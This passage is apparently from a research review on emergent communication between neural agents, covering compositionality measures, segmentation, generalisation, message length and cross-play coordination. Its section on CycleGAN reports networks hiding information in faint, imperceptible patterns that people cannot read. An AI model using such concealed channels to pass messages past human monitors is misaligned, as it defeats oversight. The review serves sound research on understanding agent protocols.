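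These measures are even harder to interpret when words are made of several symbols. Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2026), in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, constructed artificial languages to test them. One language gave every attribute value its own string of characters and placed the strings one after another, much as English does with words. Its topographic similarity was 0.63, but its bag-of-symbols score was 0.08, because single characters mean as little as single letters do in English. Another language was also fully systematic but used one string for each combination of two attribute values. Its topographic similarity was only 0.24, compared with 0.00 for random labels. A middling score on a real protocol could therefore come from a loosely systematic code or from a fully systematic one with an unexpected structure.

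Some measures avoid part of the problem. Residual entropy lets a group of positions stand for an attribute together. Tree reconstruction error measures how closely one can rebuild each message by combining pieces for the separate concepts according to a fixed rule. Bailey and colleagues report that when Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi tested seven measures on constructed languages, only tree reconstruction error separated all the compositional languages from the rest. But to use it, researchers must know both the concepts and the order in which to combine them. For a red ball on a brown table, they have to specify that "red" combines with "ball" before "on" is added. Researchers have this information when they construct the world themselves, but usually not when agents look at photographs.

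### Searching for word boundaries

If single symbols are more like letters than words, a translator first has to find the words. In 1955 the linguist Zellig Harris noticed that word boundaries can be found in a sequence of sounds, because the next sound becomes harder to predict when a word ends. *On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages* (Ueda, 2023) illustrates this with "natural". After "n", almost anything could follow. After "nat", the next letter may be "u" or "i", and after "natura" it must be "l". Once the word is complete, the next letter is hard to predict again.

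The measure of this uncertainty is branching entropy:

BE(s) = −Σ_a P(a | s) · log₂ P(a | s)

Here, s is the string so far and P(a | s) is how often symbol a comes next. The branching entropy is 3 bits if eight symbols are equally likely to follow, and 0 if only one ever does. The method can be used without knowing what the messages mean, which makes it useful for an unknown protocol.

Ueda, Ishii and Miyao (2022), in *創発言語でも Harrisの分節原理は成り立つのか？* ("Does Harris's articulation scheme hold in emergent languages too?"), applied Harris's scheme to a reconstruction game with 4,096 possible inputs. They represented these inputs in six ways, from a single attribute with 4,096 values to twelve attributes with two values each. Each message had 32 symbols from a vocabulary of eight. They trained four pairs of agents on each version and kept the 23 of the 24 protocols that conveyed at least 99 per cent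 of inputs correctly.

The statistics initially looked promising because, as in human languages, the next symbol became easier to predict, on average, as the preceding string got longer. This pattern did not appear reliably before training, so the agents had acquired it. Branching entropy also rose at certain points within messages, and the method placed boundaries there.

But a statistical boundary may not separate two meanings. If the segments were words for attribute values, messages about more attributes should contain more of them. Ueda, Ishii and Miyao tried nine thresholds for how sharp a rise counted as a boundary, and the number of boundaries did not grow steadily with the number of attributes at any threshold. If anything, messages tended to have the most boundaries when there was only one attribute, and so nothing to combine.

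*On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages Based on Harris's Articulation Scheme* (2023), a fuller study by the same researchers, concluded that the protocols lack meaningful word boundaries. It added two tests, both of which the protocols failed. The first was that the number of different segments should grow with the number of values, since each value needs a word. The second was that topographic similarity should be higher when changes are counted in segments rather than single symbols, because a word like "apple" has a meaning and the letter "p" does not. Ueda and Taniguchi later obtained more meaningful segments by changing the training objective.

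These failures are good evidence against words made of neighbouring symbols, but weaker evidence against stable parts in general, because the method cannot detect a part whose symbols are spread out. Gilberti and colleagues ran it and a second segmentation method on small samples of verb forms from Spanish and Arabic. Arabic often interleaves a root's consonants with a pattern of vowels. The methods found useful segments in up to 76 per cent of the Spanish samples but at most 8 per cent of the Arabic samples, although both languages have meaningful parts.

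### Building a dictionary of morphemes

A morpheme is the smallest piece of a language that has a meaning, such as "play" or "-ed" in "played". *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* searches for morphemes with an algorithm that uses both the messages and a list of what each message was about:

1. Count how often each string of symbols occurs together with each possible meaning.
2. Select the pair with the highest mutual information and add it to the dictionary.
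3. Remove that string and that meaning from the messages where they occur together.
4. Repeat with what is left.

Emergent protocols have no correct dictionary to check the result against, so the researchers tested the algorithm on languages they had generated themselves. It recovered the true morphemes much better than older methods from machine translation. On English words it found parts like "re-" and the past-tense "-ed", and on image captions it matched "stop sign" to stop signs. Its last and least certain entries were sometimes wrong.

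The researchers then applied it to five emergent protocols. Two came from games whose symbolic inputs had either four attributes with four values each or eight yes-or-no attributes. The other three came from Mu and Goodman's games with pictures of coloured shapes, described in the previous section.

| Game | Morphemes found | Symbols per morpheme | Synonymy (bits) | Ambiguity (bits) | Topographic similarity |
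|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four attributes, four values | 223 | 3.07 | 1.52 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Eight yes-or-no attributes | 156 | 2.08 | 1.91 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Shapes, single target | 1,124 | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.64 | 0.04 |
| Shapes, set of targets | 396 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Shapes, concept | 351 | 1.89 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

An ideal code for four attributes with four values needs 16 morphemes, but the algorithm found 223. Some of these are probably errors, because the algorithm does worse when morphemes overlap or when the code is partly holistic. Much of the excess seems to be synonyms. A synonymy of 1 bit corresponds to two equally common forms for each meaning, and 3 bits to eight. Synonymy was higher than ambiguity (one form with several meanings) in every protocol. The reward explains this well, since agents can lose a round because of an ambiguous message but not because of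 an extra synonym.

Most morphemes covered only one or two basic meanings, which the paper takes as a sign of some compositionality. This is limited evidence, because a language with simple morphemes can still be hard to learn. In the single-target shape game, morphemes had 1.01 basic meanings on average, the lowest of the five, but there were over a thousand of them, with about eight forms per meaning, and the language had almost no topographic similarity.

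The dictionary for the concept game has some entries that look like phrases. The string "3, 6" went with "not gray", "7, 7" with "not blue" and "4, 5" with "not yellow". These three strings share no symbol, so they show no sign of a separate word for "not". The strings for "green or yellow" (6, 12, 6, 12) and "blue or yellow" (3, 12, 3) share the symbol 12, which may be the remains of a common part. The agents could express negation and choice, but they seem to have learned at least some of these expressions whole.

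### Roots and endings

Human languages do not always give each meaning its own piece either. The Spanish ending "-amos" expresses first person, plural and present tense together, which linguists call fusion. Gilberti and colleagues looked for fusion in a game in which a receiver had to reconstruct a set of attributes from a sender's message. One attribute had many values, like verb roots, and the others had few, like tense and person. The main version had 42 roots and two grammatical attributes, one with two values and the other with three. Messages could be up to nine characters long, but the alphabet had only eight characters, so the sender could not give every root its own character. The researchers trained eight pairs of agents in each version and counted a protocol as successful if the receiver recovered at least 90 per cent of the attributes.

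One test for fusion is to treat two attributes as one and check whether topographic similarity rises. It rose by 0.18 for a constructed language with fusion and fell by 0.24 for one without. The emergent protocols fell in between, with changes of −0.04 for three attributes of 16 values each, −0.01 in the main version, and +0.04 for 42 roots and three grammatical attributes of two values each. These effects are small, but in six of the eight main protocols the pair that fused most easily was the two grammatical attributes. Chance would give two or three, since there are three possible pairs.

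Human languages show the same preference. Irregular forms such as "went", which fuse a root with a tense, are much rarer than endings that fuse tense with person. Gilberti and colleagues suggest that this is because it keeps the number of pieces small. Two attributes with two and three values require five pieces if kept separate and six if fused. Fusing 42 roots with a two-valued attribute would raise the number of pieces from 44 to 84. If this explanation is right, the similarity between how protocols and human languages group meanings may have nothing to do with human minds.

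The characters that made up a part were not always consecutive. In one protocol with 42 roots and a single six-valued attribute, messages for one value contained many e's scattered among other characters, as in "eedhedhee", "eehedebeb" and "eeedeeebe". The frequent e's seem to mark the value, but any method that cuts messages into consecutive words would miss them. The researchers note that finding such a pattern by eye does not prove that the receiver relies on it.

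Agents trained with a penalty on certain neighbouring characters provide a clearer example. Their messages for all six forms of one root contained the string "bebe", as in "bebgbebeb" and "ebcbgbebe". The six forms shared only three distinct messages, so the receiver could identify the root but not always the grammatical attributes. The protocol still met the 90 per cent standard for success. A protocol can therefore have a stable part for one attribute even if its messages do not always express another.

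Overall, these protocols were less regular than real verbs. Topographic similarity averaged 0.25 in the main version, and only one protocol, at 0.51, fell within the range of the Spanish and Arabic samples.

### Is there any grammar?

To understand a compositional language, a listener has to know how words group together as well as what they mean. In "a red ball on a brown table", for example, "red" goes with "ball" and "brown" with "table". Kato, Ueda and Miyao (2025), in *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?*, investigated whether receivers need to group symbols in any particular way.

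Their receiver used a stack, a memory in which the newest item lies on top, to read messages. At each symbol, the network set how strongly to remove old items, add a new one and read from the top, so it could build groups within groups. In a second version, the program set these strengths at random, and differently each time the receiver read the same message. In an earlier study of objects described by lists of attributes, Kato and colleagues had found that receivers with random grouping did surprisingly well, even on new objects, although random grouping should make messages in a language with grammar very hard to understand.

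The researchers suspected that such objects were too simple, so they replaced them with strings of nested brackets, which must close in the right order. With one type of bracket, the receiver only has to count the open brackets, and random grouping still worked reasonably well. With four or nine types, the receiver must also work out the order in which the different types opened. Across 24 training runs per setting, receivers with random grouping now tended to do worse than the others on new strings.

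Kato and colleagues returned to lists of attributes and added a term to the training objective that favoured predictable messages. Random grouping still tended to give the highest accuracy, but messages about unfamiliar objects became harder for its receiver to predict as training went on, whereas they became easier for the other receivers.

Nearly all the protocols in this section describe objects by simple attributes, such as red, striped and square. These attributes can be listed in any order or grouping without changing the meaning, so the tasks gave agents hardly any use for grammar. The protocols' lack of grammar is therefore weak evidence about what agents could invent.

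## Does a protocol need stable parts to describe new things?

A holistic protocol seems unable to describe anything new. Agents that have met only blue triangles and red circles have no label for a blue circle, and if the sender invented one, the receiver would have to guess its meaning. A compositional protocol avoids this problem. According to Lazaridou and Baroni, researchers have therefore seen compositionality as a precondition for generalisation, meaning success on combinations of known attributes that were absent from training. On this view, agents that generalise must have a code with parts a person could learn, and a world too varied to memorise should lead agents to develop such codes. Results from Kottur and colleagues' question game were consistent with this view, as the most readable code also did best on new objects.

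### Success on new combinations

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, tested this with a reconstruction game. The sender saw an object with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and the receiver had to name every value. The researchers trained pairs of agents on 90 per cent of the possible objects and tested them on the rest. They kept only the pairs that got more than 99.9 per cent of the training objects right.

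Agents generalised much better in larger worlds. In a world of 100 objects they got no new combinations right, while in a world of 10,000 many pairs of agents got almost all of them right. Kottur's world had only 64 objects, so its small size may explain some of the failures there.

Larger worlds also provide more training examples. To separate the two effects, the researchers drew 10,000 objects from each of several worlds of different sizes and used 9,000 of them for training. Each object had two attributes.

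| Values per attribute | Possible objects | Partners each value had in training (average) | New combinations right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 90 | 92.7% |
| 140 | 19,600 | 64 | 66.7% |
| 200 | 40,000 | 45 | 22.8% |

These agents could still fail on most new combinations after seeing each value combined with dozens of others. A person learning a code with one word per value could understand any combination after seeing each value once.

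The researchers then checked whether the protocols that generalised better were also more compositional, using topographic similarity and the two disentanglement measures from the previous section. They calculated the correlations separately for 141 combinations of world and channel. Only four showed a significant correlation on any measure, which is about what chance would produce with three tests each and a threshold of 1 per cent. But most combinations had ten or fewer successful runs. With ten runs, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.8 to pass that threshold, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

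Individual protocols provide stronger evidence. In one setting, objects had two attributes with 100 possible values each, and messages had three symbols from a vocabulary of 100. Among the protocols with over 98 per cent accuracy on new combinations of values, topographic similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 and positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72.

The researchers examined two of these protocols, both with over 99 per cent accuracy on new combinations. One had a positional score of 0.70 and the other 0.05. They shuffled the symbols in some positions between messages and recorded how often the receiver still named each attribute correctly. Guessing would be correct 1 per cent of the time.

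| Message given to the receiver | Score 0.70: attribute 1 | Score 0.70: attribute 2 | Score 0.05: attribute 1 | Score 0.05: attribute 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only position 1 intact | 1% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Only position 2 intact | 1% | 68% | 4% | 4% |
| Only position 3 intact | 89% | 1% | 8% | 5% |
| Only position 1 scrambled | 89% | 69% | 31% | 18% |
| Only position 2 scrambled | 100% | 3% | 30% | 25% |
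| Only position 3 scrambled | 1% | 100% | 15% | 20% |

The first protocol is partly readable. Position 3 usually gives the first attribute, position 2 usually gives the second, and position 1 settles the ambiguous cases. In the second protocol, no position can be translated on its own. Even when two of the three symbols were intact, the receiver named an attribute correctly at most 31 per cent of the time.

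Compositionality may still help agents generalise, even if they can do so without it. Of the protocols with a positional score above 0.5, 90 per cent let agents communicate more than 80 per cent of new combinations correctly. The same was true of only 11 per cent of protocols with a topographic similarity above 0.5, so a high score on this measure, the field's usual one, does not reliably indicate generalisation.

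### New receivers

Compositional protocols had a clearer advantage when new receivers had to learn them. Chaabouni and colleagues took pairs that generalised well, froze the sender, and trained new receivers on its messages. In the three-symbol setting above, positional disentanglement correlated at 0.87 with how fast the new receivers learned and at 0.80 with their accuracy on new combinations. The correlations were weaker for much smaller receivers (0.71 and 0.55) and for a different type of network (0.35 and 0.50), and mostly disappeared when messages had twelve symbols from a vocabulary of 50.

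The correlation was 0.80 with new receivers, but the original pairs showed no clear correlation. This is probably because the original receiver learned alongside the sender, so the two could settle on a tangled code that suited them both. A new receiver has to find the pattern in a finished code.

### Codes built by hand

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, wrote the protocols themselves so that they could control how compositional each one was. Their objects had two attributes, i₁ and i₂, with 31 numbered values each. In the plain code, the message simply listed the two values. In the tangled code, the two symbols were

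m₁ = (i₁ − i₂) mod 31 and m₂ = (i₁ + i₂) mod 31

where "mod 31" means that counting starts again after 31 values. An object with values 5 and 3 therefore has the message "5, 3" in the plain code and "2, 8" in the tangled one. Both codes give every object its own message, but a single symbol of the tangled code reveals nothing about either attribute.

The researchers trained receivers on four fifths of the objects and tested them on the rest. Receivers had to name the two attributes in one task, give their difference and sum in another, and give other arithmetic combinations in a third. The table shows how many passes through the training data one type of receiver needed to learn each task perfectly, and its accuracy on new objects.

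| Task | Plain code: passes | Tangled code: passes | Plain code: new objects | Tangled code: new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the attributes | 5.3 | 20.1 | 97% | 8% |
| Give difference and sum | 20.1 | 5.5 | 6% | 97% |
| Other arithmetic | 30.0 | 26.6 | 0% | 0% |

Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that there is nothing special about a compositional code independent of the task it is used for. They suggest that the field's interest in such codes may be "a misguided effect of our human-centric bias".

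However, the tangled code has stable parts, since its second symbol always gives the sum. Kharitonov and Baroni acknowledge that it counts as compositional under the standard definition. Their experiment therefore shows that a receiver generalises when the parts of the code match what it has to work out, even if a person would not have chosen those parts. Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, reply that in ordinary life the same factors matter for many tasks. Languages have a word for water but not for "water and the wind is blowing", because the first is more useful. Agents with a single narrow task have less reason to divide the world this way.

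The hand-built codes also don't explain Chaabouni's result. Her receivers had to name the attributes. The tangled hand-built code reached only 8 per cent on that task, yet some of her agents' tangled protocols reached 99 per cent. This may be because her largest worlds had about ten times as many objects and her senders could adapt to their receivers.

### Receivers that memorise

*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) still cites the missing correlation as the standard finding. But Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, found a strong correlation after changing how the receiver learned. They began by splitting the agents' training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, into two parts:

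loss = H(X | M) + E[ D_KL( ideal receiver ‖ actual receiver ) ]

The first part, the information loss, is the uncertainty about the object X that an ideal receiver would still have after reading the message M. The second part, the co-adaptation loss, is the average distance between the actual receiver's guesses and the ideal receiver's.

Suppose a sender uses two messages for four equally likely objects, with two objects to each message. Even an ideal receiver can then give the right object a probability of only one half, so the loss is 0.69, all of it information loss. If each object has its own message but the receiver still gives the right object a probability of one half, the loss is also 0.69, but all of it is co-adaptation loss.

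Any code that gives each object its own message reduces the information loss to zero, so this loss does not favour readable codes. The co-adaptation loss can, because a receiver that is still learning does better with a code whose pattern it can pick up. But once a receiver has memorised the training objects, it interprets their messages almost ideally, and the sender gains little from a more regular code.

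Rita and colleagues tested this with one million possible objects, each described by six attributes with ten possible values. They trained agents on only 4,000 of them. Under standard training, the information loss soon fell to almost zero even for new objects, so the sender was giving new objects distinct messages. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on training objects but rose on new ones, a sign that the agents had overfitted, or adapted too closely to the training examples.

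To prevent this, the researchers replaced the receiver with an untrained one after every update to the sender, and gave it limited training before the next update. Receivers learned too little with fewer than 50 training steps and overfitted with more than 250. In another version, the researchers stopped training each receiver when its performance on a separate set of objects no longer improved. They then trained a fresh receiver on each finished protocol and measured what share of new objects' attributes it named correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

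| How the original receiver learned | Attributes of new objects right | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously (standard) | 58% | 0.22 |
| Continuously, with the best standard remedy for overfitting | 87% | 0.30 |
| Reset, then stopped when it no longer improved | 95% | 0.39 |
| Reset, then trained for the best fixed number of steps | 95% | 0.42 |

Generalisation and topographic similarity now rose together. Rita and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no correlation because standard training produces only a narrow range of overfitted protocols. This explanation fits their own experiments better than Chaabouni's, in which topographic similarity varied widely among protocols that all generalised almost perfectly.

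The choice of receiver helps reconcile the two sets of results. Rita and colleagues tested new receivers, and Chaabouni and colleagues also found a strong correlation when they did so. A protocol's structure may therefore matter much more to a new receiver than to the sender's original partner.

Resetting the receiver changed the whole course of training, so the correlation does not prove that compositionality caused the better generalisation. The test was also easier than the figure of 4,000 in a million suggests. Each pair of values, such as a colour and a shape, appeared together in about 40 training objects on average, so only larger combinations were new. In games with photographs, stopping the receiver's training early also improved generalisation, but the gains did not coincide with higher topographic similarity.

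### A value seen only three times

Auersperger and Pecina argue that random test sets are too easy to reveal the benefits of compositionality. They used Chaabouni's world of 10,000 objects but limited one value, 0, to three training objects: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). A person who learned the word for 0 from those examples could read every other message that contained it.

Agents with Chaabouni's design got 91 per cent of ordinary new combinations right, but none of those with the rare value. Agents with a different design, which could attend to individual symbols, got 98 per cent of the ordinary combinations and 42 per cent of those with the rare value right. Their protocols also had higher topographic similarity (0.83 against 0.53). Runs whose protocols scored low on positional disentanglement or topographic similarity never succeeded with the rare value, and many runs with high scores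 also failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation, which is roughly the reverse of what Chaabouni and colleagues found.

The original agents' protocols only partly explain their failure, because the receivers also could not take full advantage of a good code. When Auersperger and Pecina gave receivers of the original design a perfectly compositional code written by hand, the receivers still got only 44 per cent of the rare-value cases right, compared with 100 per cent for the new design.

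Conklin and Smith defend compositionality in another way, in experiments reprinted in *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). They argue that the usual measures wrongly count ordinary variation, such as synonyms and free word order, as a lack of structure. In their experiments, more regular protocols generalised better early in training, but the relationship faded once protocols were regular enough for the task. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) concludes from this work that there was probably never a real mismatch between people and neural agents. But Conklin and Smith treat successful generalisation as the sign that a protocol is compositional, so their results cannot show whether agents could generalise without compositionality.

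### Generalisation as a measure of compositionality

The same problem affects Bailey and colleagues' recommendation that the field adopt generalisation and topographic similarity as its standard measures of compositionality. They warn in their own review that compositionality may be neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. They recommend these two measures largely for practical reasons, since most of the alternatives need a list of attributes that researchers rarely have for photographs.

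Generalisation is a good measure of whether agents can use their protocol in new situations, but weak evidence that the protocol has readable parts. A protocol that generalises well but has low topographic similarity may have symbols whose meanings can't be separated, or it may be a regular code with many synonyms. Bailey and colleagues want versions of topographic similarity that allow for synonyms and free word order, which would help tell these cases apart.

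Scrambling all but one symbol in a message can also help show whether synonyms explain a low score. In a code with one symbol per attribute, the intact symbol would still identify its attribute even if it had synonyms. In Chaabouni's low-scoring protocol, a single intact symbol identified an attribute at most 8 per cent of the time, so synonyms can hardly be the main reason for the low score.

To read a perfectly compositional code for that world of 10,000 objects, a human would need a dictionary of only 200 entries, one for each value of each attribute. With the tangled protocol, someone who had translations of all 9,000 training messages would still have no obvious way to read the other 1,000, although the receiver gets more than 99 per cent of them right.

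## How do protocols depend on accidents of the channel and the partner?

Training adapts a protocol to everything that affects the agents' reward, including channel properties the designer never meant to carry meaning and the habits of the one partner each agent trained with. A translator who overlooks this may look for meaning in the wrong part of a message, or compile a dictionary that fits only one pair of agents.

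### Why common things get the longest messages

In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf explained it as a way of saving effort. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) looked for the same pattern in a reconstruction game with 1,000 abstract referents. The most common referent appeared in 13 per cent of rounds, the second most common half as often, the third a third as often, and so on. Messages could have up to 30 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 40 that included an end-of-message symbol.

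The shortest possible code gives the most common referent a message containing only the end marker, the next 39 referents one symbol before the marker, and the other 960 two. The table compares average lengths, weighted by how often each message or word occurs. Random typing means picking symbols at random until the end marker comes up.

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 2.29 |
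| Arabic words | 3.14 |
| English words | 3.68 |
| Agents with a cost on length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Agents with no cost on length | 29.40 |

Without a penalty for length, nearly all messages were close to the maximum length, and the most common referents got the longest messages. According to Chaabouni and colleagues, a large survey of human and animal communication had found no system that significantly reversed Zipf's law in this way.

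To find the cause, the researchers examined networks before training. Untrained senders had no preference for long messages, and their output resembled random typing. The researchers then gave several kinds of message to 50 untrained receivers and measured how far apart the receivers' internal states were. The trained agents' messages produced the most widely separated states. Random typing came close only with an alphabet of 1,000 symbols, where the end marker is so rare that nearly all messages also reach the maximum length. Long messages are therefore easier for this kind of receiver to tell apart, and without a penalty for length, training does not push the sender towards shorter ones. The most common referents also count most towards the reward, which may be why they got the longest messages.

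Most of the extra length had no effect on the receiver. In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) trained agents on the same kind of game, replaced one symbol at a time with a random one, and checked whether the receiver's answer changed. Only 11 per cent of symbols made a difference, about three per message, and they were at the very end, so anyone who started translating at the beginning would have been studying padding. Counting only the symbols that made a difference, common referents did have shorter messages. The test may miss some symbols that matter, because the agents often repeated a symbol and the receiver might give the same answer from the remaining copies.

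Chaabouni and colleagues could restore the human pattern by adding a fixed cost for each symbol. Fewer runs then succeeded, and when the cost was too high the agents never agreed on a code. Rita and colleagues changed both agents instead:

- The "lazy" sender paid a cost for length that rose steeply with success. At 90 per cent accuracy, the cost was less than a hundredth of what it was at 100 per cent, so the agents could find a working code before they had to shorten it.
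- The "impatient" receiver guessed after every symbol, and training minimised its average error over all these guesses. Information that arrived early therefore counted for more.

With both the impatient receiver and the lazy sender, the unweighted average length fell from 29.6 symbols to 5.49, and 60 per cent of symbols mattered. The average for four human languages was 5.46. The impatient receiver alone was enough to give common referents shorter messages, but the average stayed at about 20 symbols. The lazy sender alone had almost no effect. The useful symbols were still at the end, so shorter messages made the receiver fail, and the drop in accuracy switched off the penalty on length. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* treats this as a mismatch between people and machines that disappears once the agents have human-like reasons to be brief.

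### Little more information than the task needs

Agents may send much less information than their channel allows. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), the sender saw an eight-bit number, and the receiver saw some of its bits and had to work out the rest. The sender had 1,024 symbols, enough to send the whole number every time, but the information in its messages stayed close to the minimum the receiver needed. If the receiver lacked three bits, for example, that minimum was three bits, which takes only eight different symbols.

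The exception was the version in which the receiver already had all eight bits. The sender's symbols still depended on the number, even though the receiver needed no information from the sender. When the researchers shuffled the messages between rounds, the receiver did almost as well as before, so it had been ignoring them. The pressure towards simple messages acts only when the receiver uses them.

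In a second game, the sender saw two handwritten digits and the receiver had to name the class the pair belonged to. The researchers divided the 100 possible pairs into anywhere from 2 to 100 classes. The sender saw the same images each time, but its messages carried more information only when there were more classes, so it apparently classified each pair itself and sent only the class.

Kharitonov and colleagues use this result to explain why Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents did not name the kinds of object in photographs. Naming one of about 500 kinds takes about nine bits, while comparing two images by their average brightness takes far fewer. On this account, agents will develop a word for "dog" only if the task requires one. Penalizing messages would, if anything, strengthen this tendency to send only what the task requires, and a new partner would weaken it only if that partner needed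 more information.

The tendency is weaker in some settings. When the researchers trained agents with Gumbel-softmax at higher temperatures, which made messages more like smooth blends during training, the messages carried more unnecessary information. Boldt and Mortensen, who generated a much wider variety of protocols, found that message entropy rose with success (a correlation of 0.57) but saw no strict minimisation. The synonyms that morpheme induction found in other protocols also add variety the task does not need.

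### Signals too faint to see

Networks can also exchange information through a channel that nobody designed for messages. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studies two networks trained together, one that turns aerial photographs into maps and one that turns maps into aerial photographs. Training favours realistic images, and it also favours recovering the original photograph from its map. The map therefore works like the message in a reconstruction game.

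The second network restored details that maps leave out, such as the colour of a roof, almost exactly. In one case it reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that area as solid grey. When the researchers increased the contrast of the maps, fine variations appeared in areas that had looked blank.

The researchers then added noise to the maps. Random changes of about three brightness levels out of 256, too small for a person to notice, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any noise could. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied gradually across the image had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the fine pattern, not in the visible streets and buildings. The researchers could also make the second network produce a photograph of their choice by adding a faint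 pattern to almost any map.

The hidden signal was still hard to translate after the researchers found it. They edited a tree into a photograph and recorded how the map changed, but when they added the same change to a different map, a tree did not always appear. They added noise only after training, which shows that the existing code was fragile. Training with noise might have led the network to put the information in visible features, or just in a stronger hidden pattern.

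Physical contact can also serve as a channel. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026), two simulated humanoid robots carried an object by fixed handles, and only one of them knew the target. The robots succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time without any messages, because each could sense the other's movements through its own body. Adding a message channel raised success by only 0.1 percentage points, so a transcript of the messages would have left out nearly all of how the robots coordinated.

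### Codes that fail with strangers

In Lewis's game with two states and two signals, a sender using one of the two perfect codes always fails with a receiver using the other. If separately trained pairs are equally likely to learn either code, a sender from one pair and a receiver from another will succeed half the time on average, which is no better than guessing. With n states and n signals, if every perfect code is equally likely, the average success rate is 1/n, also the same as guessing.

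Pairing agents from separate training runs in this way is called cross-play, while pairing agents that trained together is called self-play. A high self-play score cannot show whether a code is private, because both partners learned the same arbitrary choices. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) argue in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that if agents trained by the same method cannot coordinate with each other, they are unlikely to coordinate with agents trained by another method, let alone with people.

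Chauhan and Bera found a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores. In one of their tasks, a drone saw which of four sectors contained a goal and sent one of four symbols at each step to a ground vehicle. Across 25 training runs, success averaged 98 per cent in self-play and 14 per cent in cross-play. A scripted vehicle that received no messages reached the goal 24 per cent of the time, so messages from an unfamiliar drone were worse than none. Chauhan and Bera then relabelled the symbols to align the codes, but the best alignment they could construct left at least 77 per cent of the gap, so the codes differed in more than which symbol stood for which sector.

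Even agents trained together may not share a code. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs of agents earned the maximum reward even though the sender would have acted differently from the receiver on the same signal about half the time. These pairs could not adapt to a new partner. A dictionary for them would need separate entries for what an agent means when it sends a signal and how it responds when it receives that signal.

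### The symmetry argument behind Other-Play

Hu and colleagues explain the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they both get its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and earn 1. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so agents from separate training runs will agree only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would do much better by choosing the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one that both can identify without having met.

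A symmetry is a relabelling of the states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. If a training method can produce one strategy, it is just as likely to produce any relabelled version of it. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected reward when the first agent's strategy π₁ meets the second agent's strategy π₂. Other-Play maximises

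E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy after that relabelling. In the lever game, a strategy of choosing one of the nine now scores 0.11 during training, because the relabelling usually moves the partner to another lever. No relabelling can move the lever that pays 0.9, so this strategy keeps its full score.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Players give each other hints about colours and numbers, and the maximum score is 25. Swapping colours does not change the game, so in each training game the program randomly relabelled the colours separately for each agent. The researchers also tried an extra training task, in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable. They trained twelve agents in each way.

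| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play and extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores hardly differed, so they would not have revealed the problem on their own. One standard agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play removed conventions like these that depend on a particular colour. It could not rule out conventions that treat all colours alike, and in one agent any colour hint meant "play your fifth card". The extra task alone helped more than Other-Play alone, probably because it encouraged agents to rely on what hints literally reveal about the cards.

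Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with an agent trained by Other-Play and the extra task, and one with an agent trained by ordinary self-play. They averaged 15.75 points with the first agent and 9.15 with the second. The second agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Cross-play between such similar agents is therefore a weak guide to how well an agent will play with people. A high score may only mean that agents with the same design develop the same odd habits, though a low score is still a clear warning.

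Hu and colleagues also argued that Other-Play is the best method for designers who can agree on how to train their agents but not on labels. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is not quite right, because several incompatible strategies can tie for the best Other-Play score, and separate runs may then choose different ones. A tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem but is itself an arbitrary convention. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the formal problem does not capture the original aim.

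### Shuffling the symbols

Agents can also learn to set up a new code each time they meet. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* tests this with three possible observations and five symbols. First, a teacher and a student see the same three observations one after another, and the teacher sends a symbol with each. Then the teacher alone sees one of the three again and sends a symbol, and the student has to identify the observation.

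Under ordinary training, agents ignored the opportunity to teach and stored a fixed code in their weights. They were always right in self-play but only 39 per cent of the time with strangers, where guessing would give 33 per cent. The paper compares two remedies:

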